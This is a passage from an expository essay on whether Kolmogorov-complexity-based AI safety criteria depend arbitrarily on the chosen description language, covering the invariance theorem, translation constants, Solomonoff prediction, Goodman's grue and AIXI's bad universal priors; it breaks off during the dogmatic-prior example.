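# Does the choice of description language make simplicity-based AI safety criteria arbitrary?

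## Program length as a measure of simplicity, and its use in AI safety

Some proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe rely on simplicity-based safety criteria, which are rules that permit, prefer or trust a plan, concept or hypothesis because its description is short. A designer might let an AI act only when the effects of the action have a short description, require it to reason in simple concepts, or have it adopt the simplest account of what people want. Such rules are attractive because a plan whose effects can be described briefly leaves less room for unwelcome surprises, and a person has some hope of checking it.

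The difficulty is that a description's length depends on its language. A melody that takes one line of musical notation takes a page of English prose, but a cake recipe is shorter in English. If an AI and its supervisors use different languages, a plan may be short in one and long in the other, so whoever writes a rule about short descriptions has to decide whose language to measure them in.

In computer science, the standard measure of how short an object's description can get is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. AI safety proposals that appeal to simplicity usually borrow this measure. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), three people arrived at it independently in the 1960s: Ray Solomonoff from the problem of induction, Andrei Kolmogorov from the question of how much information an object contains, and Gregory Chaitin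 from the nature of randomness.

### Description length

Descriptions in ordinary language don't work for this purpose because they lead to contradictions. The classic example is Berry's paradox, which Bertrand Russell published in 1908 and credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) gives a version about the first binary string, in dictionary order, that no string of fewer than 1,000 binary digits describes. The paper's English definition of this string has 106 characters, which take up 742 binary digits in a standard seven-bit code. The definition is therefore itself a string of fewer than 1,000 digits that describes the string, which is a contradiction.

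Kolmogorov avoided the Berry paradox by counting only programs as descriptions. A program on a fixed machine either prints the object or doesn't, so nobody has to interpret it. The Berry sentence no longer counts as a description, because no program can carry out the search it calls for.

A description language, then, is a fixed rule that turns finite strings (programs) into the objects they describe. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program for any other computer, given a suitable translator. Each universal machine U defines a description language, in which a program p describes whatever U prints on running p. The description length of an object x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x:

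K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| stands for the number of bits in p. The unit matters. Anyone who bundled eight bits into one letter of a larger alphabet would divide every length by eight without making anything simpler, so the theory counts in bits throughout. It also asks, in the version that most authors write as K, that programs be self-delimiting: the machine must be able to tell from the program itself where the program ends. An older version without this condition gives slightly smaller numbers, with a difference that grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length.

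The string that repeats 01 a million times is two million bits long, but an instruction to print 01 a million times produces it. Bédard's other example is the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Their frequencies show no pattern that a coder could exploit, and coding them one by one takes four bits each, or forty billion bits in all. A program of a few lines can produce the same digits by summing a well-known series.

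Exact figures are available for languages that are small enough. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp describes a language he invented, whose universal machine is a 232-bit program in that same language. A 55-bit program prints exactly 65,536 ones, which the file compressors gzip and bzip2 reduce to 344 and 352 bits. A 167-bit program prints an endless sequence that marks which numbers are prime. A string with no pattern can't be shortened this way, but a program that copies it out is only 4 bits longer than the string, provided the machine can see where its input stops.

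These numbers depend on Tromp's language as well as on the strings. A different language would give different numbers, so a safety rule that uses a number of bits, or compares two such numbers, also depends on the choice of language.

### The invariance theorem

The central result of the theory puts a bound on that difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

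|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is the invariance theorem, and its proof takes one idea. Write an interpreter for V that runs on U: a program i that makes U read whatever follows as a program for V, and carry it out. Now let q be the shortest program with which V prints x, so that q is K_V(x) bits long. Put i in front of q. The combined string is a program for U and it prints x, so the shortest program for x on U can be no longer than that:

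K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |i|

By the same argument, an interpreter j for U that runs on V gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |j|, so c can be the larger of |i| and |j|. The length of each interpreter is the translation constant for that direction, and the two constants need not be equal.

U has to find where the interpreter stops and the program for V begins. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff first do this by writing the interpreter's length before the interpreter, as a row of ones followed by a zero, which turns an interpreter of e bits into a prefix of 2e + 1 bits. A shorter encoding writes the length in binary and adds only about 2 log e + 3 bits to the interpreter. For an interpreter of 400 bits, the prefix is 801 bits with the first method and 419 with the second, so encoding the length can by itself double a translation constant.

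The theorem fails for some universal machines. Bédard mentions one that can simulate any other machine but accepts the other machine's program only as a row of identical digits, with the number of digits encoding the program. A 100-bit program then becomes a row of more than 10^30 digits, and no constant bounds the increase in length. The theorem holds for universal machines that accept another machine's program unchanged after a header, as ordinary programming languages do. The shortest LISP and Python programs for a string therefore differ in length by at most some number of bits that is the same for every string. Tromp gives a figure for a smaller case, an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck (a deliberately minimal language with eight instructions) written in a byte-based variant of his own language. He does not supply an interpreter for the reverse direction.

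To measure the simplicity of a plan or concept by program length, someone must also encode it as a string of bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove that the choice of encoding changes the length by at most another constant, provided a program can convert each encoding into the other. That is a mild assumption for two ways of writing an integer, but a much stronger one for two models of the world.

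In the theorem, the constant depends only on the two machines, so the same constant covers every object, however large. A different pair of machines may need a different constant, and there is no upper limit on how big it can be. For example, given any universal machine U, we can build another that does nothing unless its input begins with a million zeros, and then runs the rest of the input as U would. The new machine is also universal, but every description on it is a million bits longer than on U.

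That machine is wasteful, but it lengthens all programs alike, so comparisons between them don't change. Other machines do change the comparisons. Delahaye and Zenil (2008) observe in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* that, for any two strings of different complexity, one can construct a universal machine that reverses which one is more complex.

The trick extends to any finite list. Suppose someone wants A to count as the simplest of three objects, followed by B and then C. The new machine prints A when it reads 10, B when it reads 110, and C when it reads 1110. If an input starts with four zeros, the machine runs the rest as a program for U. The machine is universal because it can run any program for U this way. Any such input is at least five bits long, so the shortest descriptions of A, B and C are two, three and four bits long. For n objects, n + 1 zeros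 are enough. The method works for any objects, so A could be the contents of a national library and C a single digit.

The library's complexity is now "buried" in the machine, to use Delahaye and Zenil's word, and it reappears in the translation constant. The new machine prints A from two bits, so an interpreter for it on U must be at least K_U(A) − 2 bits long. Otherwise, the interpreter plus those two bits would give U a description of A shorter than the shortest one. In principle, a machine that gives a particular object an unusually short description can always be recognised by the length of the interpreter that an ordinary machine needs for it. But this presupposes some agreement about which machines are ordinary, and the theorem applies equally to all of them.

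### Limits, rankings and priors

How much damage a translation constant can do depends on what a safety criterion does with K, and criteria differ in this.

A *limit* permits an object x if K(x) is at most some number b. For example, an AI may carry out a plan only if a program of at most 5,000 bits describes the changes that the plan would make to the world. (Impact measures, which score how much an action changes the world, can work in this way.)

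A *ranking* places x above y if K(x) is smaller than K(y). For example, an AI that could justify a decision by either of two concepts might have to use the one with the shorter definition.

A *prior* assigns initial probabilities to hypotheses rather than choosing one. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit of description halves the weight. An AI that infers people's preferences from their behaviour could start with such a prior over the possible preferences and revise the probabilities as it observes more of their behaviour.

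Programs are required to be self-delimiting because of the prior. In Solomonoff's original proposal, the weight of a string x is the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that print it. Bédard explains the difficulty that held up this proposal, which is that the sum is infinite if programs need not be self-delimiting. Some machine prints x whatever its input, so on a universal machine, the header for that machine followed by any string is a program for x. There are 2^n such strings of length n, each contributing a factor of 2^−n, so every length adds the same amount to the sum. No self-delimiting program is a continuation of another, so by Kraft's inequality, the weights of all programs for all objects sum to at most 1.

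The forms also respond differently to the same change of language. Switching to the machine that requires a million zeros before it does anything preserves every ranking, and it preserves the odds between any two hypotheses because both probabilities shrink by the same factor. But it makes a limit of 5,000 bits impossible to meet. A limit depends on absolute lengths, while rankings and prior odds depend only on differences between lengths. Other changes of language can alter those differences too.

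### A human language and an AI's

For example, let H be a language in which people describe things and M the language of an AI, each with its own universal machine. Suppose the interpreter for M written in H takes 400 bits, and the interpreter for H written in M takes 600. These sizes are optimistic, but Kolmogorov, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, supposed that reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

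Putting the interpreters in front of programs, as in the proof, gives two inequalities for every object x:

K_H(x) ≤ K_M(x) + 400

K_M(x) ≤ K_H(x) + 600

An object's shortest description in M is therefore at most 400 bits shorter and at most 600 bits longer than its shortest description in H. The theorem doesn't specify where in that range a particular object falls, and two objects can fall at opposite ends.

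Suppose first that people rank plans in H. Plan x takes 2,000 bits and plan y takes 2,900, so x is simpler by 900. In M, plan x might take as many as 2,600 bits and plan y as few as 2,500, in which case the AI would rank them the other way round. If y takes 3,100 bits in H, that cannot happen: x still takes at most 2,600 bits in M, and y takes at least 2,700. In general, let g be the amount by which x is simpler than y in H. Then

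K_M(y) − K_M(x) ≥ (K_H(y) − 400) − (K_H(x) + 600) = g − 1,000

The ranking is certain to stay the same only if the gap exceeds 1,000 bits, the sum of the two translation constants. At exactly 1,000 bits, the two plans could tie.

A limit needs more thought, because people have to choose the number that the AI applies. Suppose they want to permit only objects with K_H(x) at most b, but the AI measures length in M. If they used b as the limit in M, some objects over the intended limit would pass, because an object that takes b bits in M can take b + 400 in H. To keep all of them out, the limit in M has to be b − 400. Then any object that passes satisfies K_H(x) ≤ (b − 400) + 400 = b.

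The stricter limit may also exclude objects that people meant to permit. An object's length in M may be as much as K_H(x) + 600, so it is certain to pass only if K_H(x) + 600 ≤ b − 400, or K_H(x) ≤ b − 1,000. The AI may therefore refuse objects whose length in the human language is between b − 1,000 and b.

| Intended limit b in H | Limit to apply in M | Certain to pass | May pass or fail | Certain to fail |
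|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | nothing | up to 1,000 bits in H | over 1,000 bits in H |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | up to 1,000 bits in H | 1,001 to 2,000 | over 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,600 | up to 4,000 bits in H | 4,001 to 5,000 | over 5,000 |

With b = 1,000, the rule is safe but useless. The interpreter for H alone exceeds the 600-bit allowance, so no plan is guaranteed to be simple enough for the AI, however simple it is for people. Some plans may still pass if they happen to have short descriptions in M that don't need the interpreter.

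With b = 5,000, the rule is guaranteed to permit anything that people can describe in 4,000 bits. Most permitted objects need longer descriptions, because each additional bit roughly doubles the number of available programs, but the great majority of those objects are patternless strings that no one would propose as a plan. The value of the guarantee depends on whether the plans people actually need fit within 4,000 bits, which cannot be determined by arithmetic.

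Under a simplicity prior, the odds between two hypotheses are 2 raised to the difference between their description lengths. Switching from H to M can change that difference by up to 1,000 bits in either direction, so it can change the odds by a factor of up to 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Suppose one account of a person's preferences is 20 bits shorter than another in H. A prior in H favours it by about a million to one. For a prior in M, the theorem allows any odds from 2^1,020 to one in its favour to 2^980 to one against it. Data can eventually outweigh such a prior, but the AI may have to act before then.

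These are all worst cases. Two languages with translation constants of 400 and 600 bits could give exactly the same length to every plan that matters, or they could differ by the full amount on those plans. The two constants alone are not enough to determine which.

### Certifying simplicity and complexity

So far the example has taken the values of K as known. No program can compute them in general, whatever the language.

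Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find. To show that K(x) is at most 5,000, it is enough to produce a program of 5,000 bits or fewer and run it to confirm that it prints x. A systematic search can also run all the short programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length falls as the search goes on and reaches K(x) after some finite time. But there is no general way to tell when it has reached K(x), because a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether that program will ever print x.

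Bédard's proof that K is uncomputable is based on Berry's paradox. If some program could compute K, we could use it to build a second program that goes through the strings one at a time, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity exceeds B. This second program consists of the program for K, some fixed instructions, and the number B, which takes about 2 log B + 1 bits to write in self-delimiting form. If the fixed parts come to 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the whole program takes under 1,030 bits. But it prints a string that, by construction, no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

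Kolmogorov showed that there is also no method for computing even a poor lower bound on K that rises without limit as the strings get more complex. The same argument proves this.

Chaitin proved that for any set of true axioms that a program can list, there is a number N such that no proof from those axioms can show that a particular string has complexity greater than N. N is at most the complexity of the axioms plus a constant.

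Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff show by counting that, of all strings of a given length, more than 99.9 per cent have a complexity of at least that length minus 10 bits. Someone who tosses a coin a million times can therefore be almost certain that the resulting string has a complexity close to a million bits, but no one can prove it unless the axioms are themselves enormously complex.

A program can certify that a description is simple, but there is no way to certify that a description's complexity is above a modest level. This asymmetry is rather convenient for a limit on complexity. An AI that wants permission for a plan can present a program of at most b − 400 bits in M. Anyone who doubts it can add the 400-bit interpreter to the front to get a program in H of at most b bits that prints the same description. If the AI finds no such program, the plan does not go ahead. This rule will block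 some simple plans, which makes the AI less useful, but no plan over the limit gets through.

Rankings are harder to establish. A 2,000-bit program for x shows that K(x) is at most 2,000, but showing that x is simpler than y also requires a lower bound on K(y), because y must have no program as short as x's shortest one. In practice, a ranking compares the shortest programs found so far, so a better search for y can overturn it even if the description language stays the same. A prior has the same problem. Finding a program for a hypothesis gives a lower bound on its weight, but the odds depend just as much on the rival hypothesis, whose estimated weight may rise when someone finds a shorter program for it.

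Levin proposed a variant of K that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This makes the search finite, because a program that runs for too long cannot have the lowest total. The variant still depends on the choice between H and M, because an interpreter adds running time as well as length.

Translation constants are a kind of description length, so the limits on certification apply to them too. Writing a 400-bit interpreter proves that 400 bits are enough, but in general no one can prove that it is the shortest possible. The 1,000 bits in the example are therefore an upper bound on the disagreement between H and M, which a shorter interpreter might lower.

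## The view that the choice of language hardly matters

Many researchers who use description length think they can safely ignore translation constants. A constant stays the same size as the data grow, so its influence fades, and it is small to begin with between languages that anyone would want to use. If they are right, a designer who builds a safety criterion on K can pick any sensible language.

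### Solomonoff prediction

The argument from growing data rests on Solomonoff prediction, a method of predicting how a sequence will continue by weighing all the programs that could have printed the part seen so far. For a universal machine U and a string x of observed digits, let

P_U(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

where the sum covers every program p that makes U print x, with or without more digits after it. (A program that only adds superfluous digits to a shorter one doesn't count separately.) Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe this as the probability that U prints x when its input is random noise. If someone tosses a coin for each digit of the input, a particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so short programs carry most of the weight. The probability that the next digit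 is 1 is P_U(x1) / P_U(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print x and then a 1.

If a program generates the data, this method makes at most K mistakes, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the whole infinite sequence. That program alone contributes 2^−K to P_U(x) for every opening segment x, so P_U(x) never falls below 2^−K. But P_U(x) is at most the product of the probabilities that the method gave to the successive digits of x, so that product can't fall below 2^−K either. Suppose we always predict the digit with the higher probability. Whenever we are wrong, the correct digit had a probability of at most one half, so the product at least halves. This can happen at most K times. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version that also counts partial errors. If we add up, over all digits, how far the probability of the correct digit fell short of 1, the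 total is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K.

A change of language can now do only limited harm. In the earlier example, an interpreter for the human language H written in the AI's language M takes 600 bits. A sequence with a 2,000-bit program in H therefore has a program of at most 2,600 bits in M, so the guaranteed limit on mistakes rises from 2,000 to at most 2,600. Over a million predictions, this raises the maximum error rate from 0.2 to at most 0.26 per cent. Over a billion, the increase is at most 0.00006 percentage points.

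Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for data that are partly random. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the expected squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones add up to a finite total of at most the description length of the distribution times ln 2, plus a constant.

The same thing happens to the odds between two hypotheses. An observation that is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other doubles the odds in favor of the first, which cancels one bit of prior difference against it. The table shows roughly how many independent observations it takes, on average, to cancel a given difference. It assumes that each observation has two possible outcomes, and that the wrong hypothesis gives them equal probability while the right one correctly gives one of them a higher probability.

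| Prior difference | Right hypothesis gives 100% | Gives 90% | Gives 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 20 | 38 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 1,900 | 138,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 18,800 | 1.4 million |

In the earlier example, switching from H to M could turn a 20-bit advantage for one account of a person's preferences into a 980-bit disadvantage. If that account is correct and predicts choices with 90 per cent confidence, fewer than 2,000 observed choices are enough to offset that disadvantage. A company that logs its customers' clicks might collect that many in a minute.

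Rathmanner and Hutter expect the choice of machine to make little difference to predictions that start from enough background knowledge. They also give a bound on the errors still to come after n digits, which depends mainly on how many more bits a program needs to describe the true process once it has those digits. In their example, a sequence repeats one complicated image of about a million bits. The bound is about a million before the image first appears but tiny after it has appeared once, because a short program can copy the image from the data. They therefore suggest placing everything already known, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the new data, so that the string is already long before the first new prediction.

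### How large the constant is in practice

These results hold for any finite constant, but whether they are reassuring depends on its size. Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits comes from a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote. He doubted that anyone could single out one language without being arbitrary, but he thought that the complexity of *War and Peace* would in effect have a single value. A novel of that length takes several million bits even after good compression, so a few hundred bits more or less would change the total by only about 0.01 per cent.

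Hutter made this expectation an explicit premise, the short compiler assumption. The assumption is that for any two natural formal systems, a single short program on one can interpret every program on the other. Tailor-made machines, such as the earlier one that prints a library from two bits, don't count as natural.

The weak point of this view is the word "natural". Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts, but they admit that no such reference machine exists and that looking for the most natural one would be circular. They therefore propose using any intuitively natural machine as the reference, since by the short compiler assumption all such machines give about the same description lengths. That is a reasonable convention, but it can't support the assumption itself. Whether the languages people build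 have short interpreters for one another is an empirical question, and programmers have written enough very small interpreters to give some idea of the answer.

| Language interpreted | Interpreter written in | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | itself | 232 |
| Its byte-based variant | binary lambda calculus | 355 |
| Brainfuck | the byte-based variant | 829 |
| Binary lambda calculus | x86-64 machine code | 3,064 |
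| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| LambdaLisp | binary lambda calculus | 163,654 |

The 232, 355 and 829 bits are Tromp's figures for his own language and its relatives. He also gives values for constants that textbooks leave unspecified. For example, describing two strings together takes at most 657 bits more than describing the first and then describing the second given the first one's shortest program. The machine-code version, from Justine's *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (2022), runs on an ordinary Linux computer. It reads each binary digit of a program from a separate byte, which makes programs eight times as long. Keeping them at their original length would take some extra code to unpack the digits. The C version, which takes 650 bytes without its decorative layout, is on the website of the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs.

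An estimate of hundreds of bits is about right between minimal languages, but a real processor or C takes thousands. LambdaLisp, a feature-rich version of the programming language LISP, takes far more than the tens of thousands that Kolmogorov thought unlikely, although a bare-bones LISP would take much less. All of these figures are only upper bounds.

People don't describe the world in any of these languages. If a language has "hospital" and "consent" among its basic terms, an interpreter for it on a bare machine would have to contain their definitions. Two languages that share most of their definitions might still have short interpreters for each other. Nobody has written interpreters between a human vocabulary and an AI's internal one, so we can only guess their length.

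Interpreter lengths give only an upper bound on how much two languages can disagree, and the actual disagreement may be far smaller. Delahaye and Zenil tried to measure it on very short strings, for which a constant of even a hundred bits would outweigh everything else. They relied on a theorem that the probability of a random program printing x is 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor, so strings that come up often should be simple. They compared two kinds of device, the 4,096 Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on a tape) with two internal states and two symbols, and the 256 elementary cellular automata, which update a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours. They ran each device once on a background of zeros and once on a background of ones. For strings of length n, they ran the devices for 10n steps. They also used more devices as n increased, and at n = 12 they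 used nearly all of them.

Delahaye and Zenil then grouped each string with its mirror image and with the strings made by swapping zeros and ones, since all of these should be equally complex, and ranked the groups by frequency. The two rankings matched exactly for lengths 2 and 3, but there were only two groups to rank at length 2 and three at length 3. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, was 0.94 at length 4, fell to 0.44 at length 6, and settled at about 0.8 from length 9 to 12. Correlations between the frequencies themselves were higher, above 0.9 at every length except 3.

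This is evidence that two models of computation can agree without anyone having designed them to, but it covers very little of the subject. Symmetry sorts the strings of length 12 into 1,056 groups, and the comparison covers only 11 of them. The longest ranking, which has 15 groups at length 6, gives the weakest correlation. Even with a rank correlation of 0.8, about one pair in five is typically ranked in opposite orders, which is a lot if a safety criterion has to choose between two plans. Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that the rankings converge as the experiments grow, but they have not proved it. They also note in their introduction that the constants play a major role in practice.

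Later experiments were much larger. One, listed in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* by Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), went through some 9.7 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols and took 450 days of computing. The paper also cites earlier studies in which different sets of Turing machines, and cellular automata, again gave correlated results. The absolute complexity values are less reassuring. In one worked example, the string that repeats 01 six times gets a complexity of 27 bits, more than twice its length. Zenil and colleagues also warn that the invariance theorem can't be used to determine how long a string must be before the choice of machine stops mattering.

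### Decisions that cannot wait for evidence

The error bound applies to an infinite sequence of predictions, but a supervisor who has to approve or reject an AI's plan is judging a single finite plan, usually only once.

If the supervisor applies a limit, more data won't help, because K_H(x) and K_M(x) are fixed for a given plan x. The only remaining reassurance is that the constant may be small compared with the plan. Describing everything a plan would change might take millions of bits, and a few hundred more or less will rarely decide whether it falls under a limit of ten million. Rankings don't benefit in the same way, because they depend on the differences between plans, and two plans of about five million bits each may differ by only 300.

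With a prior the evidence does accumulate, but the bound allows up to K mistakes at any point, and it counts a wrongly predicted disaster the same as a wrongly predicted click. For single predictions, Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probability of a zero after n ones is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This is tiny for large n, but it doesn't fall steadily, because some large numbers have short descriptions, so a zero is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. If the ones stand for harmless actions by an AI, how safe the next action looks depends partly on how simple the number of past actions is, and K(n) depends on the language. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the language matters for short sequences, since for any short string and any finite continuation of it, there is a universal machine whose prior predicts that continuation.

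Their remedy was to add background knowledge until the string is long. This works when the knowledge bears on the question. Observations change the odds between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses give those observations different probabilities. Two accounts of what patients want might agree about every case in an AI's records but disagree about a kind of emergency that has never come up. A billion more records of familiar cases would leave the odds between them where the prior put them, and the prior depends on the language. The first observation that distinguishes them might be the result of the AI's decision in that emergency.

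### Neth's dilemma

Even someone who can wait for more data faces a problem, because no program can compute P_U(x), for the same reason that none can compute K. The usual reply is that computable approximations are good enough. Rathmanner and Hutter compare this to chess, where searching every possible continuation would give perfect play. No computer could finish that search, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching a small part of it. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this reply conflicts with the one about growing data.

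The exact priors converge. Because H has a 400-bit interpreter for M, P_H(x) is at least 2^−400 times P_M(x) for every x. In the other direction, P_M(x) is at least 2^−600 times P_H(x). Anything with positive probability under one prior therefore has positive probability under the other. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 therefore guarantees that, with probability 1, the two priors' predictions about all future events converge as both are updated on the same data.

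Computable priors need not be related in this way. Neth's argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior p, the construction gives a binary sequence that starts with 0 and always continues with the digit that is less probable under p, given the digits so far. A program can produce this sequence because p is computable. But p gives each digit after the first a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first 21 digits a probability below one in a million, and the whole sequence a probability of zero.

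Every computable prior p therefore rules out some computable pattern. A second computable prior q, which might start from a different language or cut off the search for programs at a different point, may rule out a different one. If q allows a pattern that p excludes, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, in this situation, q assigns some positive probability to the two priors moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data. The general guarantee that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate therefore holds for the uncomputable priors but not for their computable approximations.

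A defender could reply that the exact prior is what she really believes and that the approximation is just her way of calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent, human or artificial, can have an uncomputable prior.

A better answer is to cover a large class of patterns that a computer can handle, rather than every computable pattern, and give each one a positive weight. Context tree weighting, an algorithm that Rathmanner and Hutter recommend as an efficient approximation, does this for all prediction rules of a certain form in which the next digit depends on at most d of the preceding ones. The number of such rules grows doubly exponentially with d, but the algorithm can calculate the weighted average of all their predictions exactly and quickly. Two versions that weight the same rules differently do converge, because neither excludes a rule that the other allows.

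Someone who can't decide between two computable priors can also average them. The average gives every string at least half the probability that the better one gives it, so it is at most one bit worse. With a thousand candidates, the average is at most ten bits worse than the best. Hedging between languages this way loses little, provided that a good one is among the candidates.

Neth anticipates such restrictions and objects that they bring in assumptions about the world, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. This seems right as a criticism of Solomonoff prediction as a foundation for science. An engineer has less reason to object, because she can state the assumption and ask whether it is plausible. But the assumption only gives her convergence in the long run, which does not help with the one-off decisions.

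The restriction leaves out Putnam's sequence for a prior p, which takes slightly more computation than p because each step runs p and reverses its answer. The weather is unlikely to behave like that, but an opponent with enough computing power to simulate the predictor could do it on purpose. Some of the AI systems that safety researchers worry about would be opponents of that kind.

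## The view that the choice of language can settle the outcome

On this view, evidence never corrects some poor choices of description language. The language determines which hypothesis counts as simple, and an agent that acts on that hypothesis may never see the evidence against it. This is a problem for anyone who defends simplicity by arguing that the language matters only at first, because evidence eventually corrects a poor choice.

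### Green and grue

Philosophers had the first half of this argument before anyone measured simplicity in bits. Nelson Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, say the start of 2040, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second generalisation implies that emeralds not examined before 2040 are blue.

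Whether grue has a more complicated definition than green depends on which words are basic. If green and blue are basic, the definition of grue needs a date and two colours. Goodman also introduced the word "bleen", for objects that are blue if someone examines them before 2040 and green otherwise. For a person who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words, the definition of green needs the date, because an object is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2040, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Banning every concept that refers to a time would rule out good concepts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives an example from cosmology, the concept of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

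Suppose the date and the two clauses take 50 bits to state. A simplicity prior in our language then favours green over grue by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion to one, and a prior in the other language favours grue by the same factor. No observation before 2040 changes these odds, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. Yet the translation constant is small, since an interpreter between the languages contains little more than the two definitions.

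Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that Goodman's argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the two pairs of words, and that this requirement defeats the argument. Ordinary knowledge seems to break the symmetry. We know that traces of chromium make emeralds green, and nothing in that chemistry changes in 2040. A speaker of the grue language could restore the symmetry only by also rewriting the chemistry, and then the physics behind it.

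The grue language does a predictor little harm. Early in 2040 someone will dig up a green emerald, which will refute the grue hypothesis, and this will happen whatever anyone predicted. An agent that has to act can't count on seeing such evidence, because its observations depend on its actions.

### AIXI and the actions it never tries

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that adds actions to Solomonoff prediction. At each step it takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI begins with a simplicity prior over all environments that a program can describe, giving each environment ν a weight of about 2^−K(ν), and updates these weights as it observes more. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, on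 a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest weighted average value across all the environments.

No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as an ideal. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that also predict their own behaviour.

For prediction, the priors of any two universal machines stay within constant factors of each other on every string. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant. AIXI keeps part of this guarantee, because it learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes whichever machine it starts from. But to choose well, it must also know what rewards the other actions would have brought. It gets no data on those, so its estimate for an action it never takes can stay the same as in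 the prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an agent with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button giving 0 forever and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before.

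At the start, trying the second button once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should experiment. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing. The probability that the second button will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent goes back to the first button and stays there. If the second button starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will not discover this and will collect only half of the available reward from then on.

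That agent has a fairly sensible prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how bad a universal prior can be and constructed two examples.

### The indifference prior

Suppose AIXI has a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build a machine U′ that uses the first m digits of any program, one per step, to decide what to do with the agent's actions. If the digit for a step is 0, U′ passes on the action unchanged, and if it is 1, U′ swaps the action for the other one. U′ then runs the rest of the program on U with the resulting actions. U′ is universal because it behaves exactly like U when the first m digits are all zeros.

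All rows of switches have the same length, so they have the same weight. Whichever action the agent takes at a given step, half the weight belongs to programs in which the environment receives a 0 and half to programs in which it receives a 1. Both actions therefore have the same expected reward. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own switch and earlier steps give no information about it. Every policy is optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

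This prior is easy to dismiss. The result holds only if the agent lives no longer than m steps, where m is the length in bits of an interpreter for U on U′. For an agent that lives for a million steps, the language must therefore have a translation constant of at least a million bits.

### The dogmatic prior

A much smaller change is enough to fix an agent's behaviour. Leike and Hutter start from AIXI's original prior ξ and any policy π that a program can compute, however foolish. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. They then mix the two:

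ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. (The weights can add up to less than 1, but not more.) Because ξ gives some weight to every environment, ξ′ does too, which makes ξ′ a universal prior as well.

Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse, and π is the policy of watering the plants at noon. This policy earns an average reward of 0.3, while watering at dawn would earn 0.9. Let ε be 0.01.

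At the start, ν has a weight of 0.5 and ξ a weight of 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1. The agent waters at noon and looks at the result. Both ν and ξ gave that result the same probability, because ν copies ξ while the agent follows π. The ratio therefore stays at 100 to 1, even after a million harvests.

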